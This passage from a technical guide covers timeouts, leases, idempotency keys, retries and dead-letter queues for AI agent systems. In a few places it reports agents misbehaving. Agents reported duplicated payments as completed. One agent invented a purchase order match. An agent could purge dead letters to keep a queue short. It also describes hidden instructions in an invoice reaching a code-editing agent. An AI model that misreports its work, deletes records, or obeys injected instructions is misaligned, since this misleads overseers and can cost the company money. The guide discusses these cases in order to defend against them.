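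An orchestrator can lose track of a task while waiting for a response. The receiving agent creates the task's identifier and sends it with the response. If the orchestrator's timeout expires before the response arrives, it lacks the identifier it needs to check on the task or request its cancellation. It can still request a list of recent tasks and look for a likely match. For long jobs, it is better to set "returnImmediately" to true so that the orchestrator has the identifier before it starts waiting.

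Long chains are hard to follow for a similar reason. If agent A gives a task to B and B gives part of it to C, B and C each create their own task identifier. The caller cannot choose the identifier for a new task, and the specification does not require one for the whole chain. If C then sends the work back to A, it looks like a new task to A.

Developers can add the missing limits through an extension. A2A messages have a metadata field for additional values, which could hold the deadline, the number of hops left, the remaining budget and an identifier for the original request. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes how Twilio, a communications company, used an extension to let agents announce their latency, or how long they take to respond, because A2A's standard description of an agent does not include it. An orchestrator with four minutes left could then avoid an agent that usually takes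 ten.

A caller cannot require an agent to support an extension, although an agent can require this of its callers. If the agent doesn't support the version that the caller requests, the A2A Protocol recommends that it ignore the extension and continue. A deadline in the metadata could therefore have no effect and produce no error. The caller should check the agent's published description for the extension before sending the task. If the extension is missing, the caller can choose another agent, or rely on its own timeout and accept that the work may continue after it stops waiting.

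### Deadline, lifespan and liveliness in robots

Robots need the same kinds of limits on a much shorter timescale. ROS 2, a set of software libraries for building robots, usually sends messages through DDS (Data Distribution Service), a standard for exchanging data between programs. One program publishes messages on a named topic, such as the robot's speed, and other programs subscribe to it. Three settings limit how old or how infrequent the messages may be.

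The deadline setting is the longest acceptable gap between one message and the next. It works like an idle timeout, not a time by which a task must finish. If a sensor normally reports ten times a second and the deadline is 200 milliseconds, the system signals a missed deadline soon after the reports stop. The publisher states the longest gap it guarantees, and the subscriber states the longest gap it accepts. If the publisher's gap is longer than the subscriber's, the two do not connect.

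Lifespan is a message expiry limit. Suppose an agent tells a warehouse robot to drive forward, and the command arrives three seconds late, after a person has stepped into the robot's path. If the command has a lifespan of half a second, the system discards it. The agent isn't notified, so the robot should report which commands it has carried out.

Liveliness is a lease that a publisher has to keep renewing to count as alive. In automatic mode, DDS renews the lease while the publisher's process is running, so a program stuck in a loop still appears healthy. In manual mode, the program's own code has to renew it, which is better evidence that the program is working.

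In ROS 2, all three durations are effectively unlimited by default, so a developer has to set them. The developer also has to write the code that stops the robot, because a missed deadline or a lost lease only produces a signal.

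## Stopping the work when the time is up

A timeout ends the caller's wait, but the other agent may carry on working, as the invoice worker did when it began a third attempt after the orchestrator had stopped waiting. Asking the agent to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. In the MCP Tasks extension, a client that no longer needs a result sends a cancellation request, which the server must acknowledge. Model Context Protocol calls this cancellation cooperative, meaning that the server decides whether and when to stop. The acknowledgement therefore doesn't show that the work has ended. The task may keep the status "working" afterwards, and it may still end as "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

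The extension also lets the client delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request. That is harmless for a document search, but for a payment the orchestrator should keep the task identifier and check until the task reaches a final status. If the status is "completed", the payment should not be made again. If it is "cancelled", the orchestrator still can't tell from the status which steps had already taken effect.

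### The steps of a full stop

To stop the agent's run as well as the caller's wait, something outside the agent must be able to cut off its tools, revoke its credentials and end its process, in the right order.

1. Refuse new actions. The program that passes the agent's tool calls to outside services rejects every further call from this run, even if the agent is in the middle of a step.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, meaning its passwords and access keys. An agent with command-line access may have copied a key into a script that bypasses the tool program.
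3. End the process and everything it started, including sub-agents on other machines and background scripts like those in *Agents of Chaos*.
4. Release the agent's locks. If this comes earlier, another agent can start on the same record while the old one is still writing to it.
5. Save the partial results and mark them as incomplete. Anything that existed only in the agent's memory is gone by now, which is one reason to have a soft deadline before the hard timeout.
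6. Record what the agent has already done outside the system, such as payments and emails, including any request that never got a reply.

The last step depends on the tool program logging each request before sending it. If the program logs a request only when the reply arrives, a payment in progress when the work is stopped will be missing from the log.

The third step is easier if each agent runs as a separate process under a supervisor, a program that restarts it after a crash. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system built this way. During a 23-day deployment with one operator, supervision handled 714 model timeouts and several agent crashes without manual intervention.

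### Freeing the slot that a hung agent holds

Many systems run only a fixed number of agents at once, so a hung run also holds up other work. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) draws on more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks. In one report, sub-agents that had finished their work kept their slots for over 11 minutes. In another, background tasks filled every slot and blocked a user's message for more than six hours.

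AgentRM sits between the agents and the models and gives users' messages priority over background work. A turn is one message and the agent's response to it. Every five seconds, AgentRM's "reaper" scans for hanging turns that have held a slot for more than 30 seconds. It retries each one and ends it if the retry fails.

She tested the design in simulation on five workloads and compared it with three simpler schedulers, none of which recovered any hung turns. The table compares AgentRM with the scheduler that handles turns in order of arrival. The last column gives the delay that only the slowest 5% of turns exceeded.

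| Workload | Turns | Share that hang | Hung turns left holding a slot | Slot time wasted | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 27 | 5% | 1 → 0 | 81 → 0 s | 70 → 4 s |
| Burst | 30 | 8% | 1 → 0 | 34 → 0 s | 50 → 47 s |
| High load | 280 | 10% | 29 → 7 | 2,272 → 140 s | 640 → 323 s |
| Rate-limit waves | 149 | 5–40% | 15 → 4 | 996 → 80 s | 90 → 43 s |
| Faulty | 63 | 30% | 20 → 5 | 2,441 → 97 s | 563 → 78 s |

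These figures are good, but weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that AgentRM eliminated hung turns (0 compared with 29). Under high load, 7 turns hung, compared with 29. The abstract's 86% cut in delay and 168% rise in throughput match the results for the faulty workload. Under high load, delay fell by about 50% and throughput rose by 68%, but 269 of the 280 turns still lagged by more than 30 seconds.

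The simulation also assumed that a hung turn had a 50% chance of succeeding when retried, and the recoveries follow from that assumption. A real reaper would have to tell a hung turn from a slow one. She did not compare AgentRM with a plain hard timeout on each turn, which might have achieved much of the same gain. The results therefore support freeing slots promptly, but not AgentRM's design specifically.

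### When a stalled agent wakes up

A stop can also fail because the agent is unreachable, for example when its machine has frozen or lost its connection. The system then needs a way to reassign the task without the first agent's cooperation, such as a lease.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed the idea for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. While a workstation held a lease on a file, the server needed that workstation's approval before anyone could change the file. If the workstation had crashed, the server waited for the lease to run out. They calculated that a 10-second lease kept the server's load within 5% of what it would be with leases that never expired. With a lease that short, a crashed workstation delayed other users by 10 seconds at most.

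The holder has to treat its lease as slightly shorter than the server does:

usable time = time granted − delivery time − allowance for clock error.

If a five-minute lease allows one second for delivery and four seconds for clock error, the holder has 295 seconds. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's too slow by more than the four-second allowance, the server can reassign the task while the first holder still treats its lease as valid. Errors in the other direction only cause extra renewals.

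Even with perfect clocks, a lease alone cannot stop an agent from acting after the lease expires. Suppose agent A takes a five-minute lease on an invoice at 10:00 and decides to approve it, but its machine freezes at 10:02, before it sends the approval. The lease expires at 10:05, and the orchestrator gives the invoice to agent B. B finds that someone has changed the supplier's bank details and marks the invoice as disputed at 10:08. At 10:12, A's machine resumes and sends the approval. The approval overwrites the dispute, and the company may pay a fraudster.

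A can write after its lease has expired even if it checks the lease just before writing, because its machine can freeze between the check and the write (Kleppmann, 2016). The network can also delay the request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time anyone takes the lease. If A receives 33, then B, which takes the lease next, receives 34. Each sends its number with every write. The accounting system stores the highest number it has processed for the invoice and rejects any write with a lower one, so it refuses A's approval at 10:12. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google's lock service supplies such numbers and notes that the check takes a single "if" statement in the file server. etcd, a data store that also offers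 locks, comes with two small programs that reproduce the fault and the fix.

If A's machine had resumed at 10:07, before B had written anything, the highest number in the accounting system would have been 33, and A's approval would have been accepted. To prevent this, B's program should register its token with the accounting system before B reads the invoice, or the accounting system can query the lock service for the current token.

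A fencing token works only if the receiving system checks it, and most mail servers and payment services don't. For these cases, Chubby has a mechanism that Burrows calls imperfect but easier. If a holder fails without releasing its lock, Chubby stops anyone else from taking the lock for a set period of up to one minute. This covers everyday delays, but not GitHub's 90 seconds or the seven minutes between the end of A's lease and A's late approval.

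Locks that agents manage for themselves can go wrong in more ordinary ways. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an account of running hundreds of agents on one project. Lin reports that the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

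A lease would have freed the locks that agents abandoned, but agents could still have ignored the lock, and Lin writes that locking was a bottleneck even when it worked. Cursor replaced locking with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This resembles a fencing token in that the file's storage enforces the rule, whatever the agent does. Lin found the new rule simpler and more robust, but agents now avoided difficult tasks, so Cursor moved to a design where planning agents create tasks and workers only carry them out.

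### Paying the same invoice twice

Fencing does not help when the current holder of a task sends the same request twice. Suppose the payment agent times out after 60 seconds, but the payment service takes 70 seconds to pay. Even if the agent checks the list of recent payments before it tries again, the first payment will not be there yet.

| Seconds | Without an idempotency key | With the same key on both requests |
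| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The agent requests a payment of €4,000 | The agent requests a payment of €4,000 |
| 60 | The agent's wait times out | The agent's wait times out |
| 62 | The agent finds no payment in the list | The agent finds no payment in the list |
| 63 | The agent sends the request again | The agent sends the request again |
| 65 | The second request pays €4,000 | The service recognises the key and starts no new payment |
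| 70 | The first request pays another €4,000 | The first request pays €4,000 |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no amount of checking can solve this if nobody knows how long a request may remain under way. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually send the payment again if the first request was lost. Until the first payment appears in the list, the agent cannot tell a delayed request from a lost one, so if the delay is long enough, it will send the payment again and the supplier will be paid twice.

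Waiting works if the delay has a known limit. If no request can take effect more than 30 seconds after the timeout, and the payment list is at most 20 seconds out of date, a check at 60 + 30 + 20 = 110 seconds is conclusive. But few services document such a limit.

Li measured the problem with nine models in a simulated office with billing, email and other services, over 25,930 runs. When the request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still under way, they duplicated it in 56%. Newer models duplicate actions less often but are still not safe. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites Li's figures for late requests as 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its report would not have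 alerted anyone.

An idempotency key lets the service recognise the second request as a repeat. When Li let every action accept a key, the agents used one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. Every remaining duplicate involved an agent that had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried, so the service could not match the two requests.

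Every request for the same payment must therefore carry the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. The key therefore changes if the orchestrator moves the invoice from agent A to agent B. It also changes if the blocks are an hour long and the two requests fall on either side of 11:00. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from selected inputs instead, which avoids both faults but would treat two genuine payments with the same inputs as one. The safest choice for an invoice is a key that the orchestrator creates once, from the invoice number and instalment number, and stores with the task.

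Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* sets a default of 24 hours, after which the same key counts as new. If a clerk finds the failed payment on Monday and resends it on Wednesday, the key no longer prevents a duplicate, so the clerk has to check whether the first payment went through.

The program that makes the tool calls should attach the key. There is no reason to leave the choice to a model, and models do not make it reliably. Liu and colleagues showed models a timed-out request, its valid key and a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt described the invalid one as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered only four software tasks and a few wordings.

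### When only a refund is left

If the payment service doesn't accept keys, or the money has already gone out twice, the company can reverse the effect only with a compensating action, here a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this approach to the saga, a design from database research. A saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each step with an operation that undoes it. If the job fails, the program runs these operations for the completed steps, starting with the most recent one.

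*POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that work this way. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS records executed actions in a stack that an undo agent works back through. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, since the model may invent either. A developer can easily avoid this for payments by specifying the refund together with the payment tool and having the program store the payment's number when the payment succeeds.

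A refund can be duplicated in the same way as a payment. If the refund request times out and the agent repeats it, the service may refund both payments and leave the supplier with nothing. The request needs its own idempotency key and must identify the payment it reverses.

Compensation also does not fully undo an action. Li counts a duplicate payment as a duplicate even if it is refunded, because the customer was still charged. An email cannot be unsent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorization for the last kind. It also warns that one agent's rollback may affect others. For example, if a reporting agent has already included both payments in the monthly accounts, someone has to correct those too.

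The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, so an operator should assume that a framework has none unless its documentation describes one.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Stopping some tasks partway is more dangerous than letting them finish late. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new database, and a hard timeout ends the run after 6,000. If the payment program already reads the new database, it won't find the other 4,000 suppliers. Stopping a robot arm partway is worse, because if the timeout cuts the power while the arm is holding a crate above a walkway, the crate may fall.

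In such cases the timeout should move the work to a state that is safe for as long as necessary without further action from the agent. For the migration, that means the old database stays in use until every record is in the new one, and then a single final step switches the payment program over. If the work stops before that step, it leaves an unfinished copy that nothing reads. Chubby supports a similar method. Burrows explains that if a program loses its session partway through a series of changes, only the end of the series is lost, so a final write can mark the whole change as complete.

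For the arm, the resting state might be the crate on the floor and the brakes on. The agent can't be responsible for reaching that state, because it may have hung. An ordinary control program on the robot has to lower the crate when the agent's lease lapses, and it needs enough power and time to do so. If lowering takes four seconds and another robot may enter the area when the lease ends, the control program must start at least four seconds before then. Standing still can also be unsafe, for example if the robot blocks a fire exit.

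An agent that has lost contact may be able to pause instead of stopping completely. When a Chubby client cannot confirm that its session is still valid, it holds back its calls, sends the application a "jeopardy" warning and waits for a further period, 45 seconds by default. The application can suspend its work during this period. If contact returns, the application continues without a restart. Otherwise, the client reports that the session has expired. An invoice agent could similarly finish its current calculation but send no payment until it has renewed its lease.

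A short part of the work, such as the final switch between databases, may still have no safe stopping point. The program should check the clock before that step and start it only if the remaining time covers the longest the step can take. If the switch can take three minutes and two are left, the program keeps the old database in use and leaves the switch for another run.

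## Retrying, and when to move a task to the dead-letter queue

When a run ends without a result, the orchestrator must decide whether to retry the task. It classifies the failure, retries only if the fault may be temporary, waits longer before each new attempt, stops after a fixed number of attempts, and then moves the task to the dead-letter queue.

The first step is to classify the fault, because a retry helps only with faults that can go away without a repair. A web service's error code gives a first indication. According to Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a code for a server error may justify a retry, while a code for an error in the request usually means that the same request will fail again. The distinction isn't perfect, since a request for a record that another machine has just created may fail now and succeed a second later.

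| Failure | Example | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief fault | The model service is unavailable for a moment | Retry after a short wait |
| Overload | The service tells the client to slow down | Retry after a longer wait |
| No reply to an action | A payment request times out | Retry only with the same idempotency key |
| Hung run | The checking agent is silent for 30 minutes | Start a new attempt, up to the limit |
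| Permanent fault | The agent lacks permission to open the invoice | Dead-letter the task at once |

Whether a failure is permanent can depend on what changes in the retry. *Silent Async Agent Failures* (tianpan.co) counts an invoice file that is too long for the model to read as a permanent failure, while *Dead Letters for Agents* (also tianpan.co) suggests retrying with a more capable model. Both can be right, because an identical retry will fail but a model that accepts longer input may succeed.

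A failure may also originate in an earlier step than the one that fails. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 kinds of agent failure, drawn from 55 studies. Eight arise only while the agent is reasoning or planning, for example when a request contains two incompatible goals. Such a fault may first show up as a failed tool call, and retrying the call does not fix the plan.

For faults that may pass, the usual schedule is exponential backoff with jitter, which doubles the longest possible wait after each failure and picks a random time within it:

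wait before retry n = random time between 0 and the smaller of (base × 2ⁿ⁻¹) and a fixed maximum.

With a base of one minute and a maximum of ten, the waits are up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 10 minutes. Randomizing the waits matters when many agents fail together. If 200 agents hit a limit at 10:00 and each waits exactly a minute, all 200 hit it again at 10:01. Random waits of up to a minute spread the retries out to about three a second.

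The base delay should depend on the fault. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is changing the retry defaults in the software development kits (SDKs) that developers use to call its services. From November 2026, the base delay will be 50 milliseconds after a brief fault and one second after an instruction to slow down.

Backoff alone would let a client retry forever at the maximum wait, so Amazon almost always also limits the number of retries. The waits use up some of the task's overall time too. Three invoice attempts of up to 32 minutes each, with a wait of up to one minute after the first and two minutes after the second, can take 99 minutes.

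### How retries multiply

When several layers of software each retry the same call, the attempts multiply. Suppose an agent's loop calls a gateway, which calls a payment tool, which uses an SDK to call the accounting database. If the loop, the gateway and the SDK each make up to three attempts, one request can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the database. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example of three layers with four attempts each, which makes 64 calls. Amazon gives an example of five layers with three attempts each, which makes 243.

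The multiplication is very small until the database is close to failing completely. If each call fails independently with probability f, the lowest layer makes 1 + f + f² calls on average and fails with probability f³. Each call from the next layer up therefore fails with probability f³.

| Share of database calls that fail | Average database calls per request |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
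| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

A test on a healthy system would therefore miss the problem, and the load rises most steeply when the database can least handle it.

To avoid this, tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three retries of an operation across the whole stack. If the SDK retries three times, the gateway and the agent loop don't retry. Amazon also prefers to retry at a single point, but notes that a retry at the top layer can waste work already done in the layers below. The waste is large with agents, because a one-second fault in a model call could trigger a new ten-minute run.

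A sensible division is for the SDK to retry brief faults in single calls and for the orchestrator to retry hung runs. When the SDK runs out of retries, it should say so in its error so that no other layer retries the call. The language model is another such layer, since it can respond to an error message by calling the tool again. The program that makes the tool calls therefore has to count attempts and refuse any beyond the limit.

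### How retries keep a system down

Retries can prolong an outage after its original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger, such as a surge in requests, overloads the system. The overload causes extra work, such as retries, which keeps the system overloaded after demand returns to normal.

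Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and then retry up to five times. The simulation raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered in the remaining 30 minutes when its queue had room for 35 requests, but not when it had room for 150.

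The difference comes from the lengths of the queues. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up and sent another. The server stays busy, but almost none of its answers are useful. If every request fails and uses all its retries, five new requests a second become as many as 30, three times what the server can handle. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which is within the clients' timeout.

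The clients in this example had a fixed number of retries, and the server still stayed down. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that finite retries do not remove the problem, but exponential backoff did remove it in their model. They consider it better for the server to handle original requests before retries, because this avoids the delay that backoff adds. An orchestrator can do the same by keeping second and third attempts in a separate queue and taking from it only when no new invoices are waiting.

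Real outages show the same pattern. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours, and in over 55% of cases operators had to throttle or drop requests to recover. Companies tend to publish reports only on serious incidents, so these figures describe severe cases. None of the reports concerned AI agents, but agents that share a model service also resend requests that time out, and each request takes far longer to serve than a typical web request.

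### What a circuit breaker does

A retry limit applies to each task separately, so a thousand tasks limited to three attempts each can still make three thousand attempts against a service that is down. A circuit breaker is ordinary code that counts the service's recent failures across all tasks and blocks all calls to it once they pass a threshold. After a pause, it typically lets one test call through. If the call succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the pause starts again.

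Suppose the accounting system goes down at 02:00 with 1,000 invoices waiting. Without a circuit breaker, the agents fetch each invoice, fail three times and move it to the dead-letter queue, so by morning the queue may hold all 1,000 although nothing is wrong with any of them. The breaker should also stop agents from fetching new invoices, because if it only makes their calls fail faster, the dead-letter queue will fill up sooner.

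Breakers also free the capacity that hung calls occupy. In an example from Google, a service receives 1,000 requests a second and has 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. If 5% of requests never complete and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hung requests alone need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests fail. If the faulty 5% failed immediately, the other 95% would be unaffected. The breaker must cover only the part that is failing, such as one supplier's website, or it will block healthy requests too.

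Amazon is cautious about circuit breakers because they switch a system abruptly between two modes, which is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. It prefers a retry budget. In the new AWS defaults, each client has 500 tokens and a retry after a brief fault uses 14, so a client can make 35 such retries if the budget isn't replenished. First attempts continue after the budget runs out, so the client can detect when the service recovers. An agent's first attempt can take ten minutes of model time, so it is reasonable to combine a circuit breaker in front of the task queue with a retry budget for single calls.

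### Amazon SQS step by step

A broker's settings can be wrong for agents. In Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS), for example, a fetched message stays hidden from other agents for a period called the visibility timeout. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* gives a default of 30 seconds, which is far too short for a ten-minute invoice check.

Suppose the operator keeps the default and sets the maximum receive count, maxReceiveCount, to three.

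| Time after the first fetch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0:00 | Agent A fetches the invoice |
| 0:30 | The message becomes visible again and agent B fetches it |
| 1:00 | Agent C fetches it |
| 1:30 | A fourth fetch would exceed the limit, so SQS moves the message to the dead-letter queue |
| 10:00 | Agent A finishes, while B and C are still working |

Three agents have worked on the invoice, and a clerk may find it in the dead-letter queue even though no attempt has failed. If the agents can make payments, they may pay the supplier three times.

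The visibility timeout must therefore be longer than the longest run. With two minutes of setup and a 30-minute hard timeout, it must exceed 32 minutes by enough time to stop the run and delete the message. But then a message whose agent crashes immediately stays hidden for over half an hour. For runs of unpredictable length, AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* suggests starting with two minutes and extending the timeout by two minutes every minute while work continues. The message then reappears within about two minutes of a crash. The program that sends the extensions must stop at the hard timeout, or a looping agent could keep the message for hours.

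SQS can hide a message from other consumers for at most 12 hours after an agent first fetches it, and extending the visibility timeout does not reset this limit. AWS advises splitting longer work into smaller steps. Even with correct settings, a standard queue may occasionally deliver a message twice, so payments still need an idempotency key.

AWS warns that viewing messages in its web console also raises their receive count, so an engineer who opens the queue to investigate a problem can push healthy tasks into the dead-letter queue. If the receive limit is one, a single failure is enough to move a task there.

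Dead letters also expire. According to AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS*, a message's age in a standard queue counts from when it entered the original queue, even after it moves to the dead-letter queue. If an invoice spends one day in the original queue and the dead-letter queue keeps messages for four days, SQS deletes it after three days there. An invoice that fails on a Friday evening could be gone before a clerk returns from a long weekend. AWS recommends a longer retention period for the dead-letter queue than for the original queue. In FIFO queues, which preserve the order of messages, the age resets when a message moves to the dead-letter queue. For payments, it is safer to copy every dead letter to permanent storage as well.

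After a repair, an operator can use redrive to send dead letters back. AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS* explains that the messages return to their original queue by default and the operator can set the rate. A low rate is wise after an outage, since a thousand invoices returning at once could overload the accounting system again.

### How many tasks become dead letters

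The earlier timeout example can be used to estimate roughly how many tasks will reach the dead-letter queue. An attempt succeeded with probability 0.559, 0.760 or 0.798 under timeouts of 12, 30 and 60 minutes, respectively. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a task fails three times with probability (1 − p)³.

Poison tasks break the independence. The table also shows what happens if 5% of invoices always hang and the rest behave as before.

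| Timeout | Dead letters per 1,000, no poison tasks | Dead letters per 1,000, 5% poison tasks | Agent time spent on poison tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 86 | 131 | 35 hours |
| 30 minutes | 14 | 63 | 80 hours |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 58 | 155 hours |

No timeout brings the number of dead letters below 50 in 1,000. Going from 30 to 60 minutes prevents only about five of them and adds 75 hours spent on invoices that can never succeed. Adding attempts has the same limitation. Six attempts of 12 minutes reduce the dead letters from 131 to 57, but double the time spent on poison tasks to 70 hours.

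With a 12-minute timeout, 62% of the dead letters are also ordinary invoices that failed three times by chance, compared with only 14% at 60 minutes. If an operator replays a sample of dead letters and most succeed, they should suspect that the timeout is too short or that there are too few attempts. If most fail again, the invoices or the agent's tools need attention.

### What a dead letter must hold

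An ordinary dead letter contains the message and some details of the error. Messaging libraries such as NServiceBus add these details automatically, but they don't record what an agent did during its run. For an agent's dead letter, *Dead Letters for Agents* lists the original request, the tool calls, the type of failure, earlier attempts and the saved state. An operator should add the outside effects, the versions and the expiry time.

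| What to store | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| The original request | The agent's own later summary of the task may have drifted from it |
| Every tool call with its inputs and reply | Finding where the run went wrong |
| Partial results and the position in the plan | Continuing without repeating finished steps |
| Payments, emails and other outside effects, with their idempotency keys | Avoiding a second payment |
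| Type of failure and the count of all attempts, including replays | Choosing the next step and preventing endless replays |
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Knowing whether a replay tests the same system |
| Time at which the task expires | Checking whether the work is still wanted |

The program that runs the agent has to write this record as the run proceeds. Saved partial results make retries faster and can also prevent duplicate effects. AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP01 Implement a resilient messaging layer* points out that if a seven-step job fails at step five without saved progress, the next attempt repeats the first four steps and may duplicate their effects.

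Even with a complete record, replaying the task may not reproduce the failure. The model's choices vary from run to run, and since the first run the provider may have changed the model or the supplier's website may have started working again. If the first run made a payment before it failed, the replay may find the invoice already paid and finish without reaching the faulty step. An engineer can instead feed the model's and tools' recorded replies back into the surrounding program. This tests the ordinary code exactly, but it doesn't test how the model would act now.

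One successful replay is weak evidence that the fault is fixed. If a task fails in 20% of runs, three replays in a row will all succeed 51% of the time even if nothing has been fixed. It takes 14 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. These replays should run on copies of the company's systems, so that they don't send repeated emails.

### Failures that never reach the queue

A task becomes a dead letter only if some program registers a failure. If an agent invents a purchase order number and reports a match, no program registers a failure, so the agent's program deletes the message as though the task had succeeded. *Silent Async Agent Failures* describes a related case in which an agent stalls after four of six steps, but the system marks the job complete because the final notification went out.

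Operators can catch some of these cases by checking the result before deleting the message. For an invoice with 40 lines, ordinary code can confirm that the report covers all 40 and that the order number exists in the purchasing system. If either check fails, the attempt counts as a failure and the usual rules apply. These checks won't catch a report that covers every line but misjudges one.

### Letting an agent empty the queue

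Sorting dead letters is slow work that people tend to put off, so they are tempted to give it to an agent. *Dead-letter queues are the ultimate agentic feedback loop* (February 2026) describes a case in which Ramon Smits gave this work to Claude. Claude grouped the 47 dead letters by error type and message type. For each group, it followed the message through the logs from the first attempt to the last and compared this with what the code was supposed to do. Each of its three reports linked to the log search behind it so that developers could check the analysis.

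This single practitioner's account leaves out whether the repair worked and whether the 47 messages then went through. They were also ordinary software messages with precise error records, so they are easier to diagnose than an agent's failed tasks. Still, reducing 47 items to three likely causes saves time, and a mistake in that diagnosis does little harm if a person checks the reports.

Smits proposes going much further, with a full design in which an agent adjusts retry settings, repairs code and replays the affected messages once a new version is running. He suggests that harmless changes, such as a check for empty values or a change to the retry policy, could go live without review. Both examples are doubtful. In Smits's own trial, Claude's first proposal included checks for empty values and was wrong, and a more generous retry policy can help keep an overloaded system down.

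The replay step has two further weaknesses. First, Smits treats a successful replay as proof that the problem is solved, but in the invoice example with a 12-minute timeout and 5% poison tasks, about 57% of dead letters would succeed on replay, with three new attempts each, even if the agent's repair did nothing. Second, if the messages fail again, his cycle repeats without limit, with a code change in each round. A cap on replays, similar to the two-level limit on automatic escalation in *Dead Letters for Agents*, would end the cycle, provided the count stays with the task when it returns to the original queue.

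Attackers could also exploit this arrangement. An invoice with hidden instructions may make the checking agent fail, and the invoice's text then goes to a second agent that can read the company's code and propose changes to it. The agent that sorts the queue should have read-only access and be instructed to treat everything in a dead letter as untrusted data.

An agent's permissions can depend on how easily someone can reverse its mistakes. It can group dead letters and draft repairs by itself, and it can replay tasks that only read documents, up to a fixed count. A person should approve code changes, new retry settings and any replay that can move money. Smits's strictest rule is that nobody should ever purge dead letters, because each one stands for an order or payment that someone wanted. An agent told to keep the queue short could do so by purging them, so it should not have permission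 to delete anything.

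## Handing a failed or waiting task to a person

A person may receive a task as a dead letter, after the agents have stopped working on it, or while an agent is still waiting for approval or missing information, as in A2A's input-required state. Someone can usually deal with a dead letter later that day. A waiting task can be more urgent, because the agent may be holding up others and the facts behind its request may change before anyone answers.

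| | Dead letter | Paused task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person decides | Retry, finish by hand or cancel | Approve, refuse or supply information |
| Whom to tell first | The queue's owner | Someone with authority over that action |
| Whom to tell next | A backup, then the owner's manager | A backup with the same authority, then a manager |
| When it needs an answer | Before the task or its record expires | Before the action is due |

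If many dead letters share one error, the system should alert an engineer before alerting the clerk. For example, if fifty invoices failed because the accounting system rejected the agent's password, an engineer can fix the login once, and the clerk doesn't have to decide what to do with each invoice.

Each queue needs a named owner. The tianpan.co post *approval queue nobody drains* (2026) describes a task that stayed "in progress" until a customer complained days later, because nobody was responsible for the approval queue. It recommends assigning the queue to one role, with a rota, because when five people are listed, in practice nobody does it.

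AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends escalating to a person when confidence is low, the stakes are high or the agent has used up its retries. A task that only needs a different skill should go to another agent. Low confidence is the least reliable of these triggers, since the agents in *BAGEN* often failed without giving a warning. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that hidden instructions in a document could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk, so ordinary code should make the final decision on whether an action needs approval.

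### What the person needs to see

The full record of a failed run is too long to read for every dead letter, so the clerk needs a summary, with the record available if needed. For an invoice, the summary might show that 38 of 40 lines match, that lines 12 and 31 name an order that does not exist, that no payment or email has gone out, and that all three attempts failed at the same step. The clerk can then ask the supplier about two lines instead of checking all 40.

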